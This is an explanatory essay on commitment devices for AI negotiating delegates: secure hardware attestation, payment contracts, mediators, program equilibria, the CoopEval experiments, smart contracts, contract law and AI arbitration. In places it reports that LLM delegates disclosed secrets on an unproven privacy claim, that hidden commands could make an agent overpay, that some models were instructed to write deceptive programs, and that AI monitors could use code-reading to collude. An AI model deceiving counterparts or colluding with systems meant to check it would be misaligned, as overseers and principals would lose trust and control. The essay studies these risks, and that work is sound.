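All ten models revealed less when attestation failed. When it succeeded, their reactions varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's was 71 per cent lower than with an unproven claim of security. The unproven claim alone raised average disclosure by almost half, so a dishonest investor might get secrets out of some delegates just by claiming the conversation is private.

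Bottazzi and Park became interested in this after a disappointing trial with the board game Diplomacy. They expected LLM players to form more alliances if failed talks left no trace, but the players formed fewer and weaker ones. In the later experiment, they used no secure hardware and made up the attestation results, though the models had no way to tell. Disclosure is also an imperfect measure of trust, since a delegate may hold back simply because it negotiates cautiously.

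One remedy would be to have ordinary software make the decision instead of the LLM. The software would check the attestation report and load the invention only if the report is valid, and the inventor could instruct her delegate to speak freely after that. She would still have to trust the arrangement herself, and this experiment measured the behaviour of LLMs, not people. Few inventors could check a signed hardware report, so most would probably rely on the reputation of whoever recommends the system.

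### How secure the hardware is

Researchers have broken the protections of the leading secure enclave designs several times. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* describes major weaknesses that a team under Daniel Genkin reported in October 2025. Whole industries rely on products in this field from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), states that its protection does not cover physical attacks of this type. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (September 2026) reported another successful attack on Intel's and AMD's designs.

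These gaps result partly from commercial choices. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), manufacturers gave up resistance to physical attack to keep the hardware fast. Customers therefore have to trust the cloud company to guard its machines. Neither party to a negotiation should host the hardware, and Stephenson and colleagues recommend getting evidence that the machine is in a professional data centre.

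Attackers can exploit other weaknesses without physical access to the machine. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that an ETH Zurich team found a flaw that let a malicious host read protected data and forge attestation reports. AMD has listed firmware updates to fix it. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, attestation can confirm which software is running without confirming which machine the user is connected to, so a user could check a genuine machine and send secrets to a compromised one.

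These findings weaken the case for using NDAI agreements with very valuable secrets. The formula for the maximum value depends heavily on *p*, the chance of detection, and the AMD flaw let a host read data without the customer noticing. If *p* is close to zero, so is the value that penalties can protect. Dividing a secret among three providers also helps less than the formula implies if all three use the same processor, because one flaw could expose all three.

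Current hardware is probably secure enough to protect the farmer's lowest price. A cloud company that looked at it would be risking its reputation for a number worth at most a few thousand dollars to one neighbour. The same hardware may not protect a war plan, because a rival state might spend millions and bribe data centre staff to get it, and the manufacturers don't claim that their hardware would withstand someone with that kind of access.

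## How can software make a promise binding?

Suppose the two farms on the aquifer told a mediator everything and agreed on a fair pumping limit. Each would still earn 1 more by breaking it, whatever the other did. Each earns 3 if both keep to the limit and 1 if both overdraw. If only one overdraws, it earns 4 and the other earns 0. A commitment device has to take away the gain from overdrawing. Software could do this by moving money between the farms after a breach, by running the pumps itself, or by letting each farm's pumping program read the other's before either acts.

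### A payment for overdrawing

Let the farms sign a contract under which a farm that overdraws pays the other *t*. If Farm B restrains, Farm A gets 3 by restraining and 4 − *t* by overdrawing. If B overdraws, A gets *t* by restraining, because its own profit is 0 and B pays it *t*. If A overdraws as well, the two payments cancel out and A gets 1. Restraint is therefore better for A in both cases once *t* exceeds 1. With *t* = 2, the payoffs become:

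| | Farm B restrains | Farm B overdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Farm A restrains | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |
| Farm A overdraws | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Each farm now earns one unit more by restraining itself, whatever the other does. Both restrain themselves, so neither pays. The contract needs no outside subsidy, since any payment moves from one farm to the other. If some breaches go unnoticed, *t* has to be larger.

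Both farms should have to accept the contract before it takes effect. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Jackson and Wilkie that payments each side promises on its own don't bring about cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The paper also gives an example in which a payment makes a new deal possible. One party can give up 1 to provide the other with 10, but has no reason to. If the other promises 5 in return, both end up with 5. Payments can't help much, though, when money is a poor substitute for what someone loses, such as a family heirloom or time with a child.

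### A controller that both farms can use

A game-theoretic mediator uses a rule that everyone knows in advance to choose actions for the players who hand their decisions to it. Unlike an AI mediator, it doesn't help people find terms to agree on. Monderer and Tennenholtz developed the idea in the 2000s, and Tennenholtz's *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* applies it to the prisoner's dilemma.

For the aquifer, the mediator could be a controller that can run both farms' pumps. If both farms delegate to it, it limits pumping for both. If only one delegates, it overdraws on that farm's behalf. Either farm can still choose to run its own pumps.

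| | B restrains | B overdraws | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A restrains | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 | A 0, B 4 |
| A overdraws | A 4, B 0 | A 1, B 1 | A 1, B 1 |
| A delegates | A 4, B 0 | A 1, B 1 | A 3, B 3 |

If B delegates, A gets 3 by delegating, 1 by overdrawing and 0 by restraining, so A does best to delegate too. The same holds for B, so delegation by both is an equilibrium. Delegating is also safe, because a farm that delegates never earns less than it would by overdrawing.

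In larger groups, several members might gain by leaving together. Tennenholtz reports that if *n* players are in identical positions and *n* is divisible by *k*! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*), some mediator achieves the highest possible total, and no group of up to *k* players can all gain by abandoning it. For 50 identical households on a river, the theorem rules out gains from defection by pairs but doesn't cover groups of three, because 50 is divisible by 2 but not by 6. With 48 households, it would cover groups of up to four, because 48 is divisible by 4!, or 24.

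The controller binds only the pumps connected to it. A farm with an undisclosed second well could let the controller run the first and overdraw from the second.

### Programs that read each other

Farms can also bind themselves without giving anyone else the choice. In the arrangement that Tennenholtz (2004) proposed in *Program Equilibrium*, each player submits a program and a computer runs them all. Each program can read the others before it chooses an action. Both farms could submit this one:

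*If the other program is identical to this one, restrain. Otherwise, overdraw.*

If both farms submit this program, the texts match and each farm earns 3. If B submits anything else, A's program overdraws and B earns at most 1. Neither farm can gain by changing its program alone, so the pair is what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium.

He proves that programs of this type can support a wide range of agreements. Each player has a threat point, the most it can be sure of earning when everyone else tries to hold it down. On the aquifer this is 1, because a farm whose neighbour overdraws can do no better. Any feasible outcome that gives every player at least its threat point is a program equilibrium. Some of these outcomes are very unequal. If A always restrains and B overdraws half the time, A averages 1.5 and B averages 3.5, and matching programs could enforce this as firmly as an equal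 deal. The farms still have to bargain over which programs to submit, and two programs that always overdraw are also an equilibrium.

Exact matching is also brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a harmless code comment from one programmer would make the texts differ. If the farms bought their programs from different companies, both would overdraw, even if the programs followed the same rule.

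One repair is to have programs look for proofs instead of matching text. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) analyses a program called FairBot. In the aquifer example, FairBot would show restraint if it could prove that the other program will show restraint against it, and otherwise overdraw. Two FairBots would both show restraint, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb: if a system of logic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S.

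Let S be the statement that both programs show restraint. If a proof of S exists, both programs will find it and show restraint, which makes S true. The system of logic can prove this implication from the programs' code alone, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove S. Both programs therefore find a proof of S and show restraint.

Real programs can't search forever, but the result also holds for programs that only check proofs up to a certain length, provided the limit is high enough. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues used a computer to check a version of this theory in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026). *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, stresses that the two programs don't need to be copies of each other. According to Barász and colleagues, they can even be written in different programming languages.

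FairBot also shows restraint towards a farm that would show restraint unconditionally. Barász and colleagues consider this wasteful and propose PrudentBot, which takes advantage of such a farm. PrudentBot's owner would earn more, but a community trying to save its aquifer would probably prefer FairBot.

It is hard to prove things about the software people actually use. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) notes that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network, which would rule out proof-based methods for most AI delegates. However, a program can run another program without proving anything about it. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) uses this for a simpler method. With a small probability *ε*, Oesterheld's program cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise, it simulates the other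 program's response to it and copies that response.

If two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends as soon as one of the programs cooperates unconditionally. With *ε* = 0.1, this takes nine simulations on average. The cooperative answer then passes back up the chain, and both farms limit their use. If one farm always overdraws, the other limits its use only 10 per cent of the time, so the overdrawing farm averages 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3, well below 3. Oesterheld compares the method to tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

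With three farms, simulation might never finish, because each program would have to simulate two others. With *ε* = 0.1, every simulation would start 1.8 more on average. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which fixes in advance how deep the simulations go. Simulation can then support nearly every agreement that exact matching can, and they prove that some agreements are impossible without a shared list.

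All these programs work only if others can inspect or run them, which may reveal more than their owners want to show. A delegate's instructions, for example, might include the lowest price its principal would accept. Duclaux and colleagues therefore study partial transparency, in which a program gets only limited evidence about the other one, such as its answers to questions. In their simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency led to more cooperation. They see this partly as a danger, because AI systems that are supposed to check each other could use the same methods to collude.

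### Which devices LLMs can use

The theory shows that these devices can work for players who reason well. *CoopEval*, which Tewolde and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested whether LLMs cooperate when given such devices. It compared contracts and game-theoretic mediators with two older ways to sustain cooperation, repetition and reputation. Under repetition, the same players meet again and remember what happened. Under reputation, players change partners every round but can see how a new partner behaved before. It did not test programs that read each other.

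Tewolde and colleagues first prove a theorem about games with an equilibrium that some other outcome would improve on for everyone, as mutual restraint improves on mutual overdrawing. In any such game, each of the four mechanisms can make the better outcome an equilibrium, and the players would still follow their plans after someone had deviated. For repetition and reputation, another round has to be sufficiently likely. The theorem covers the version of reputation in which players also see the histories of a partner's former partners. Tewolde and colleagues prove a weaker result for the version that shows only the partner's own history.

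The proof uses a threat to return to the bad equilibrium after any breach. On the aquifer, a farm that overdraws gains 1 this season and loses 2 in every later season, because its neighbour stops restraining. If *δ* is the chance of another season after each one, restraint pays when:

1 ≤ 2*δ* / (1 − *δ*)

This holds once *δ* reaches 1/3. The theorem doesn't rule out bad outcomes, though. Everyone defecting in every round is still an equilibrium.

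The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. The researchers told each to maximise its own points. The models played an investment game that depends on trust, a contest between sellers tempted to undercut each other, a three-player game about contributing to a common fund, and the prisoner's dilemma. They made more than 50,000 decisions in total.

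To choose a contract or mediator, each model in a game proposed one, the models voted, and each then decided whether to accept the winning proposal. Scores run from 0 (what players earn if everyone defects) to 1 (what they earn if everyone cooperates). The last column shows the scores after simulated selection, in which models that earn more become more common.

| Device | Average score | Score after selection |
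|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, including former partners' histories | 0.227 | not measured |
| Reputation, partner's own history only | 0.321 | not measured |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Game-theoretic mediator | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contract with payments | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a device, the newer models nearly always defected, and only GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games. Contracts recovered about 80 per cent of the possible gains from cooperation. The order at the top isn't certain, because the margins of error overlap between contracts and mediators, and between mediators and repetition.

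Much of the gap between mediators and contracts comes from two weak players, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, which often failed to delegate when delegating was the better choice. GPT-4o sometimes worked out which action was best and then randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable". Its average score with a mediator was 0.243, while GPT-5.2 and the Claude and Gemini models scored between 0.760 and 0.868.

Contracts increased cooperation, but its benefits were less evenly divided. Claude earned an average of 0.557, while Gemini without reasoning earned 1.138, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. A principal whose delegate signs generous contracts may therefore gain little from an agreement that benefits the group.

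The proposed contracts varied in quality, but voting usually selected a good one. In the common-fund game, 94 per cent of them made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. The investment game was harder for the models, and apart from Claude's, only 50 to 67 per cent of their contracts met that standard. One good draft was often enough, since everyone could vote for it. Two delegates might also benefit from drafting several contracts before choosing one.

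Reputation worked surprisingly badly. The models expressed uncertainty about other players' intentions in 58 per cent of their decisions. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no history. More information about former partners lowered the scores further.

To simulate selection, the researchers started with equal shares of all six models and repeatedly increased the shares of those that earned more. Without a device, this drove out GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated, and the average score fell. With repetition, mediators or contracts, the average score rose almost to 1, partly because models that used the devices badly dropped out. If people switch to whichever delegate earns them the most, these devices could lead them to choose delegates that cooperate. But the simulation included only these six models, so it didn't test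 how the devices would fare against a delegate built to exploit them.

In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde stresses that the ranking compares specific implementations. Contracts and mediators may have succeeded partly because of the proposals and voting. Reputation might have done better if the models had first agreed on what counts as bad behaviour, such as whether a player may defect against someone who has cheated others. In human markets, ratings and reviews often help establish this.

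The games were also much simpler than a contract between people. Every player knew the payoffs, breaches were visible, and payments happened automatically. *CoopEval* therefore gives good evidence that LLM delegates can use a working commitment device, but little evidence about how to build one for a promise to fix a leaking pipe or deliver goods on time.

### When LLMs can see each other's code

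LLMs could also play Tennenholtz's game, since they can read and write programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested how well LLMs read programs. They showed the models 239 human-written programs for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds against a player who always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84 per cent after they also replaced the other names in the code with meaningless strings. Programs that involved chance were harder to predict.

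These models are now old, so current ones may well do better. But even a low error rate could be a problem if the other side chooses the program, because a dishonest programmer would look for programs that readers misjudge. The test did not cover this case, since none of its strategies were written to fool an LLM.

In a second experiment, the model Kimi K2 wrote programs for both players and revised them over ten stages after seeing the opponent's previous program. Some copies had instructions to earn as much as possible, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive copies produced more programs that looked designed to mislead, but they didn't earn much more than their opponents. The honest copies lost a moderate number of points to the other types.

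Visible code did not guarantee that honesty would win under simulated selection. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest players was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the players told simply to maximise their score took over.

It is also unclear how much of the cooperation came from reading code. At every stage, the programs played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, enough for tit for tat to work without code reading. The programs examined their opponent's code much less after the first stage, as simpler strategies based on past moves took over. A single round would have been a better test of Tennenholtz's idea, because neither player could have retaliated later.

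### Deposits and smart contracts

A contract with payments can still fail if the farm that overdraws refuses to pay. Long before computers, people solved this problem with escrow, in which a third party holds money until it is clear who should have it. Each farm could deposit 2 units at the start of the season. If neither overdraws, both get their deposits back. If B overdraws, the escrow agent gives B's deposit to A, and B can't stop the payment.

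Escrow is expensive for parties with little cash. A farm that could gain $10,000 by overdrawing has to tie up more than $10,000 for the whole season to make its promise credible, and the farm most tempted to overdraw may be the least able to afford the deposit.

The farms also have to trust the escrow agent. A smart contract replaces the agent with a program on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain. For the two farms, it could work like this:

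1. The farms agree on the program and put it on the ledger, where both can read it.
2. Each farm sends its deposit to the program, which neither farm can then alter or stop.
3. At the end of the season, a meter or an inspector reports how much each farm pumped.
4. The program compares the reports with the limits and pays out the deposits.

Smart contracts are probably the closest thing in practical use to Tennenholtz's programs, because anyone can inspect their code. Cooper and colleagues list smart contracts among the interactions their theory could describe.

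The third step is the weak point. The program can read what is on the ledger, such as a deposit, but it can't measure how much water was pumped. For that it depends on an oracle, a person or device that reports outside facts to it. If B tampers with its meter, the program will return B's deposit as if B had limited its pumping. If A's meter is faulty, A may lose its deposit even though it kept the agreement. Someone then has to decide what happened, possibly after the money has been paid out.

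Smart contracts are therefore most useful when everything promised is on the ledger. Two people who want to exchange digital currencies can use a program that completes both transfers or neither, so nobody has to go first. The farmer selling her irrigation pump can't do this. A program can hold the neighbour's $7,000, but only a person or a delivery record can establish that the pump arrived and works.

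A program that nobody can stop will also carry out any mistakes in its code. In 2016, an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran on smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, and withdrew digital currency worth about $50 million. Most of Ethereum's users then adopted a change to the ledger that reversed the theft. They are unlikely to do the same for two farmers with a bug in their contract, but the reversal showed that even these contracts are binding only as long as the people who maintain the ledger allow it.

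### A price for leaving

Some agreements should be breakable, because a well might fail or a much better buyer might turn up. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm devised contracts for software agents that let either side withdraw by paying a fee set in advance.

The size of the exit fee determines when the farmer will withdraw. Suppose she agrees to sell her pump to the neighbour for $7,000, and he would otherwise have to pay $9,000 for an equivalent one. If she withdraws, he loses $2,000. With an exit fee of $2,000, she will withdraw only if someone else offers more than $9,000, which is exactly when the pump is worth more to that buyer than to the neighbour. If the fee were $500, she would withdraw for an offer of $8,000. She would gain $500, and the neighbour would lose $1,500 even after receiving the fee.

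Setting the right fee requires knowing what the neighbour would lose, and he has a reason to exaggerate it. Sandholm also noticed that if the farmer suspects the neighbour wants to withdraw too, she may wait for him to do it first, because she would then be free and collect his fee, and both may wait too long. Sandholm found that exit fees can still raise both sides' expected gains, and can make a contract possible when no fully binding one would suit both. For example, a farmer who might need her old pump if the new one fails could refuse an unconditional sale but accept one with an exit fee.

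The payment in the aquifer contract can serve the same purpose. A payment above 1 deters overdrawing in an ordinary season. But if B overdraws and A does not, A's profit falls from 3 to 0, so B must pay 3 to compensate A fully. B would then overdraw only in an emergency that made the extra water worth more than 3 to it, and A would be no worse off.

### When an agent's deal binds its principal

Most agreements between people don't run on a blockchain, so courts ultimately bind the parties. An AI delegate isn't a legal person and can't owe anyone anything, so when one makes a deal, the other side needs to know that the principal is bound, even if the principal never saw the terms.

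US law allowed software to form binding contracts before LLMs existed. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents a contract from being invalidated merely because an electronic agent helped to make it, provided the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. A farmer who sets a delegate to sell her pump will therefore have trouble getting out of the sale by arguing that she was asleep when it happened.

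The uniform act lets people undo some errors they make when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, for instance if they type the wrong quantity and the system gives them no chance to correct it. It offers much less protection to a principal whose own electronic agent makes the mistake.

The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), is a template that has legal force only where a legislature enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An unexpected result alone doesn't change this, but the other party can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

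Under such a rule, the employee in Anthropic's experiment whose agent bought him a second snowboard would probably have to keep it, because the seller could not have known he already owned one. A seller who used hidden commands to make a buyer's agent pay $50,000 for a second-hand pump would have a much weaker case. Most disputes will fall between these two examples, and a court would have to decide what the seller should have noticed.

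In 2017, a fault on the cryptocurrency platform Quoine led trading programs to exchange two currencies at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2, the trader that had profited, sued. Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2 in 2020. The majority judged whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake mainly by looking at what its programmer had known and intended when he wrote the software. That approach suits programs that follow fixed rules, but it is harder to apply to an LLM delegate, which may agree to terms that neither its developer nor its principal considered.

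A principal can reduce the risk by setting limits, but a private limit may not release him from a deal. If the neighbour tells his delegate to pay no more than $9,000 and it agrees to $9,500, the farmer can say she never knew about the limit. Announcing the limit in advance would strengthen his case but also reveal to her delegate how much he is willing to pay. It would be safer to have the payment system block anything above $9,000 and to state openly that no sale is final until the payment goes through. The farmer would then know when the neighbour was bound without learning his limit.

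## Can an AI system judge whether an agreement was broken?

An escrow program can pay out a deposit within seconds, but first someone has to decide that a party broke the agreement. Sometimes a meter reading is enough to settle this, but often the parties agree on most of the facts and disagree about what they promised. They then need a judge or an arbitrator (a private decision-maker whose ruling both sides have agreed to accept). AI could make such rulings much cheaper, which would matter even for agreements that never end in a dispute.

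### What a cheap ruling does before any dispute

Suppose the farmer sells her irrigation pump to the neighbour and promises to service it for two years. The work costs her $1,200 and is worth $2,000 to him. If she skips it, he can claim $2,000 and has an 80 per cent chance of winning. The fee for a ruling largely determines whether she keeps her promise.

| Fee for a ruling | His average result from claiming | Her average result from skipping the work |
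|---|---|---|
| $2,500, which he bears even if he wins | −$900 | +$1,200, because he won't claim |
| $2,500, which the loser bears | +$1,100 | −$2,400 |
| $50, which he bears even if he wins | +$1,550 | −$400 |

In the first row, he would spend $2,500 to recover an average of $1,600, so he doesn't claim. Both can work this out when they sign. He will pay less for the pump because he doesn't expect her to service it, and they lose the $800 in joint gains that servicing would have brought. With a $50 fee, she does better by servicing the pump, and he never has to claim.

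A low fee also makes bad claims worthwhile. If she did all the work and he had a 10 per cent chance of winning anyway, he would gain $150 on average after paying a $50 filing fee. Making the loser pay a large fee discourages such claims, but it also discourages people with good cases who couldn't afford to lose.

### How the AI Arbitrator handles a case

The best-known attempt to lower the price is the AI Arbitrator of the American Arbitration Association, a US non-profit that administers private dispute resolution. The association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced its launch that November. It initially took only two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator could decide from documents, without witnesses. According to an analysis published by Mondaq, the association built it with QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI division, and trained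 it on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards, which are arbitrators' decisions that normally bind both sides.

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and its product page, the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, set out the procedure:

1. **Consent.** Both parties agree that the AI will make a preliminary decision and that a human arbitrator will review and finalise it. If the respondent refuses, the claimant gets the filing fee back.
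2. **Submissions.** The claimant files arguments and evidence, the respondent answers and the claimant may reply. Each has ten business days. Neither the AI nor the human arbitrator considers anything else.
3. **Summaries.** The AI summarises each side's claims, evidence and legal sources, and the parties correct or comment on the summaries.
4. **Analysis.** The AI identifies and analyses the main issues, and the human arbitrator gives feedback on its work.
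5. **Draft award.** The AI writes a proposed decision with brief reasons, which can include damages and costs.
6. **Final award.** The human arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites any part of the draft, then signs and issues it.

The AI also picks the human arbitrator from the association's list. If a party objects on grounds such as bias, the association removes that person and the AI picks another.

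The third step should catch simple misreadings, such as an overlooked invoice. But the parties can't catch bad reasoning, because they never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award. They also can't tell whether the arbitrator thought the case through or signed a persuasive draft after a quick read. The procedure saves money partly because the arbitrator doesn't repeat the AI's work, so a very thorough review would reduce the savings.

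The association estimates that the tool cuts costs by 35 to 45 per cent and time by 20 to 25 per cent. It has also projected that cases will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). That would cut time by 40 to 50 per cent, about twice the first estimate. The association had few results to measure when it published these figures. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that by March 2026, four months after the launch, the tool had not yet produced its first award.

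One reason was that both sides had to consent. Once a dispute has begun, the party that expects to lose has little reason to want a fast, cheap ruling. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) points out that a contract naming the association's ordinary rules doesn't automatically opt the parties in to the AI procedure. If the neighbour wants cheap arbitration to deter the farmer from skipping the servicing, the contract should name that procedure from the start.

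In May 2026, National Law Review reported a limit of $25,000 per claim. The association has since opened the tool to commercial disputes, which must still involve only two parties and be decided on documents alone. There seems to be no published count of completed cases and no independent evaluation. It would be especially useful to know how often human arbitrators reverse the AI's proposed outcome, and whether they would have decided differently without seeing it.

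The filing fee is $2,500, which includes the human arbitrator's pay. That is reasonable for a $25,000 claim, but the neighbour, with his $2,000 claim, falls in the first row of the table unless the award makes the farmer cover the fee. As long as a qualified person has to read every case, the fee probably can't fall close to $50.

ADR Chambers (2026), a Canadian competitor, launched aiADR in August for smaller disputes, promising a fixed fee and a result in under two months. Its AI finds the facts and reaches a decision, and a human arbitrator then confirms that the reasoning is sound. The company says it taught the system "how not to hallucinate", but its announcement gives no error rate.

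### LLMs in the judge's chair

Because arbitration is usually confidential, most evidence about AI judging comes from invented cases and published court decisions. In 2025, the legal scholar Eric Posner and his co-author Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Different versions of the case made the defendant more or less sympathetic, and made precedent support or contradict the lower court's decision. Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges, but precedent did not. GPT-4o was influenced by precedent but not by sympathy, as law students had been in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried and failed to prompt it to decide more like the judges.

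In 2026, they repeated the exercise with GPT-5 and a more ordinary case, about which state's law applied to a car accident. Sixty-one federal judges had earlier reached the legally correct result 52 per cent of the time. GPT-5 reached it every time, whether the law was a precise rule or a looser standard.

This is encouraging for two businesses that want an arbitrator to apply their contract as written. But Posner and Saran could mark the answers only because the case had a correct answer. A judge who departs from the letter of the law may also be responding to something the parties would have wanted to count, such as a family emergency that caused the breach. Parties who prefer a literal reading could reasonably choose an AI arbitrator, as long as both know they are choosing a literal reading.

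Contract disputes often depend on the meaning of a word. In 2024, Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman proposed that courts use LLMs to estimate what contract language ordinarily means, a method they call generative interpretation. One of their examples comes from Hurricane Katrina, after which homeowners and insurers disagreed about whether water from broken levees counted as a "flood", which the policies excluded. The court consulted dictionaries, encyclopedias and earlier cases before deciding that it did. Arbel and Hoffman got a similar answer from LLMs at very little expense. They argue that the method would most help parties who can't afford a long fight over dictionaries and expert witnesses. But a handful of well-known cases can't show how often the method is right, and the models' training data may have included discussions of those cases.

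Larger tests have found that the answers can be unstable. Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme wrote 500 questions based on real court cases, each giving the facts and both sides' arguments and asking who should win. They asked each model the same question repeatedly, using the setting that should make its answers vary least. Claude 3.5's choice of winner changed on about 11 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o's on 43 per cent and Gemini 1.5's on about half. These were hard cases on which human judges might also disagree, but a losing party would still be unhappy to learn that another run would have decided in their favour.

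The wording of a question can also change an LLM's answer. Jonathan Choi had a model rephrase legal questions thousands of times without changing their meaning, and found that LLMs' answers depended heavily on the phrasing. Abhishek Purushothama and colleagues asked models whether insurance terms covered various events. Changing the format of the question could reverse the answer, and the models' judgements correlated only weakly to moderately with those of ordinary people. Whoever writes an AI arbitrator's instructions could therefore influence who wins without meaning to, so both parties should be able to see the instructions before they sign.

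An arbitrator can also be consistent but unfair. JudiFair, a test published in 2025, contains 177,100 descriptions of criminal cases that differ in details such as a person's background. All 16 LLMs tested on it had problems with bias or inconsistency, and newer or larger models were not significantly fairer. Criminal sentencing is very different from a dispute over a pump, but an arbitrator may also learn a party's nationality, sex or occupation from the documents. One precaution would be to remove any such details that are irrelevant to the case before the AI reads the file.

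Most of the models in these tests are old, and current ones may be more stable. GPT-5's perfect score suggests that models have improved on cases with clear answers. Repeated testing on hard contract disputes would show whether they have improved on those too.

### How random errors weaken a promise

Random mistakes favour neither side in advance, but they still reduce the incentive to keep an agreement. Suppose the neighbour will file a claim whether or not the farmer services the pump. Let *q* be the chance that the arbitrator makes her pay if she skipped the work, *e* the chance that it makes her pay if she did the work, and *V* the payment. She does better by doing the work only if:

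(*q* − *e*) × *V* > what she saves by skipping it

With *q* = 0.8, *e* = 0.1 and *V* = $2,000, the left side is $1,400. Skipping the work would save her only $1,200, so she does the work. If *e* rises to 0.3, the left side falls to $1,000 and she skips the work, because she would too often have to pay even if she did it. A larger payment would restore the incentive, but it would also make the arbitrator's mistakes more costly for people who kept their word.

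Running the AI several times and taking the majority answer could help. If each run is right 70 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of nine runs is right about 90 per cent of the time. But copies of one model tend to misread a clause in the same way, so the real improvement would be smaller. Repeated runs may be more useful for flagging uncertain cases. If five runs favour the farmer and four the neighbour, the system could send the case to a person.

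### Rulings that carry themselves out

Forethought proposes a fuller system that parties would write into their contracts. When they sign, the AI explains how it understands the terms, and the parties confirm or correct this. If a dispute arises, the AI collects documents and messages, interviews both sides and considers the case from several viewpoints, including legal precedent, common-sense morality and each party's own view. It then gives a decision with reasons. If the parties have put money in escrow, the system can release it automatically based on the decision. A losing party can pay a small fee for a deeper automated review or a larger one for human review, and can ultimately go to court. Auditors check a sample of the rulings.

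Suppose the two farms on the aquifer agree that neither will pump more than 100 units in a season. At signing, both confirm which meter to use, when the season ends and what a breach costs. Farm B's meter later shows 130. The system asks B for an explanation, B has none, and the deposit goes to A. An LLM adds little to this ruling, since simple software can compare 130 with 100. It is more useful at signing, when it can notice that a contract doesn't name a meter. If B claims that the meter was broken, the ruling depends on the evidence, and Forethought concedes that current systems can't deal with conflicting digital evidence about physical events.

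Suppose B also promised to make "reasonable efforts" to repair a leaking pipe before the dry season. B called two contractors, who were both booked until autumn. A third offered to come at once for double the usual price, and B declined. A and B agree on these facts. A says that a reasonable farmer would have paid, and B says that nobody pays double for a pipe repair. The AI can set out both arguments well, but more evidence won't settle how much money counts as reasonable. The AI might well reach different verdicts if run several times on the same case, and two experienced human arbitrators might disagree too.

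Automatic payment is risky here because if the program releases B's deposit immediately and B wins on appeal, B has to recover the money from A, who may have spent it. The program could instead hold the deposit until the appeal deadline passes, and pay immediately only for breaches that both farms defined in numbers.

The farms might do better to use the AI before they sign. It could put a dozen likely situations to them, including the contractor who charges double, and ask what each expects. They might then agree that B must pay up to one and a half times the usual price. The discussion might take only an hour. Some deals would fail at this point, but the parties would have discovered a serious disagreement while it was still easy to walk away.

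Appeals and audits also work less well for vague clauses. An automated appeal that uses the same model will often repeat the same mistake. If auditors check 200 randomly chosen rulings and find ten errors, that suggests an error rate of 5 per cent, give or take about three percentage points. This method works for meter readings, but for "reasonable efforts" the auditors first have to agree on what counts as an error. A random sample can also miss unfairness towards a small group. If one party in a hundred writes in poor English, only about two of the 200 files will come from such a party.

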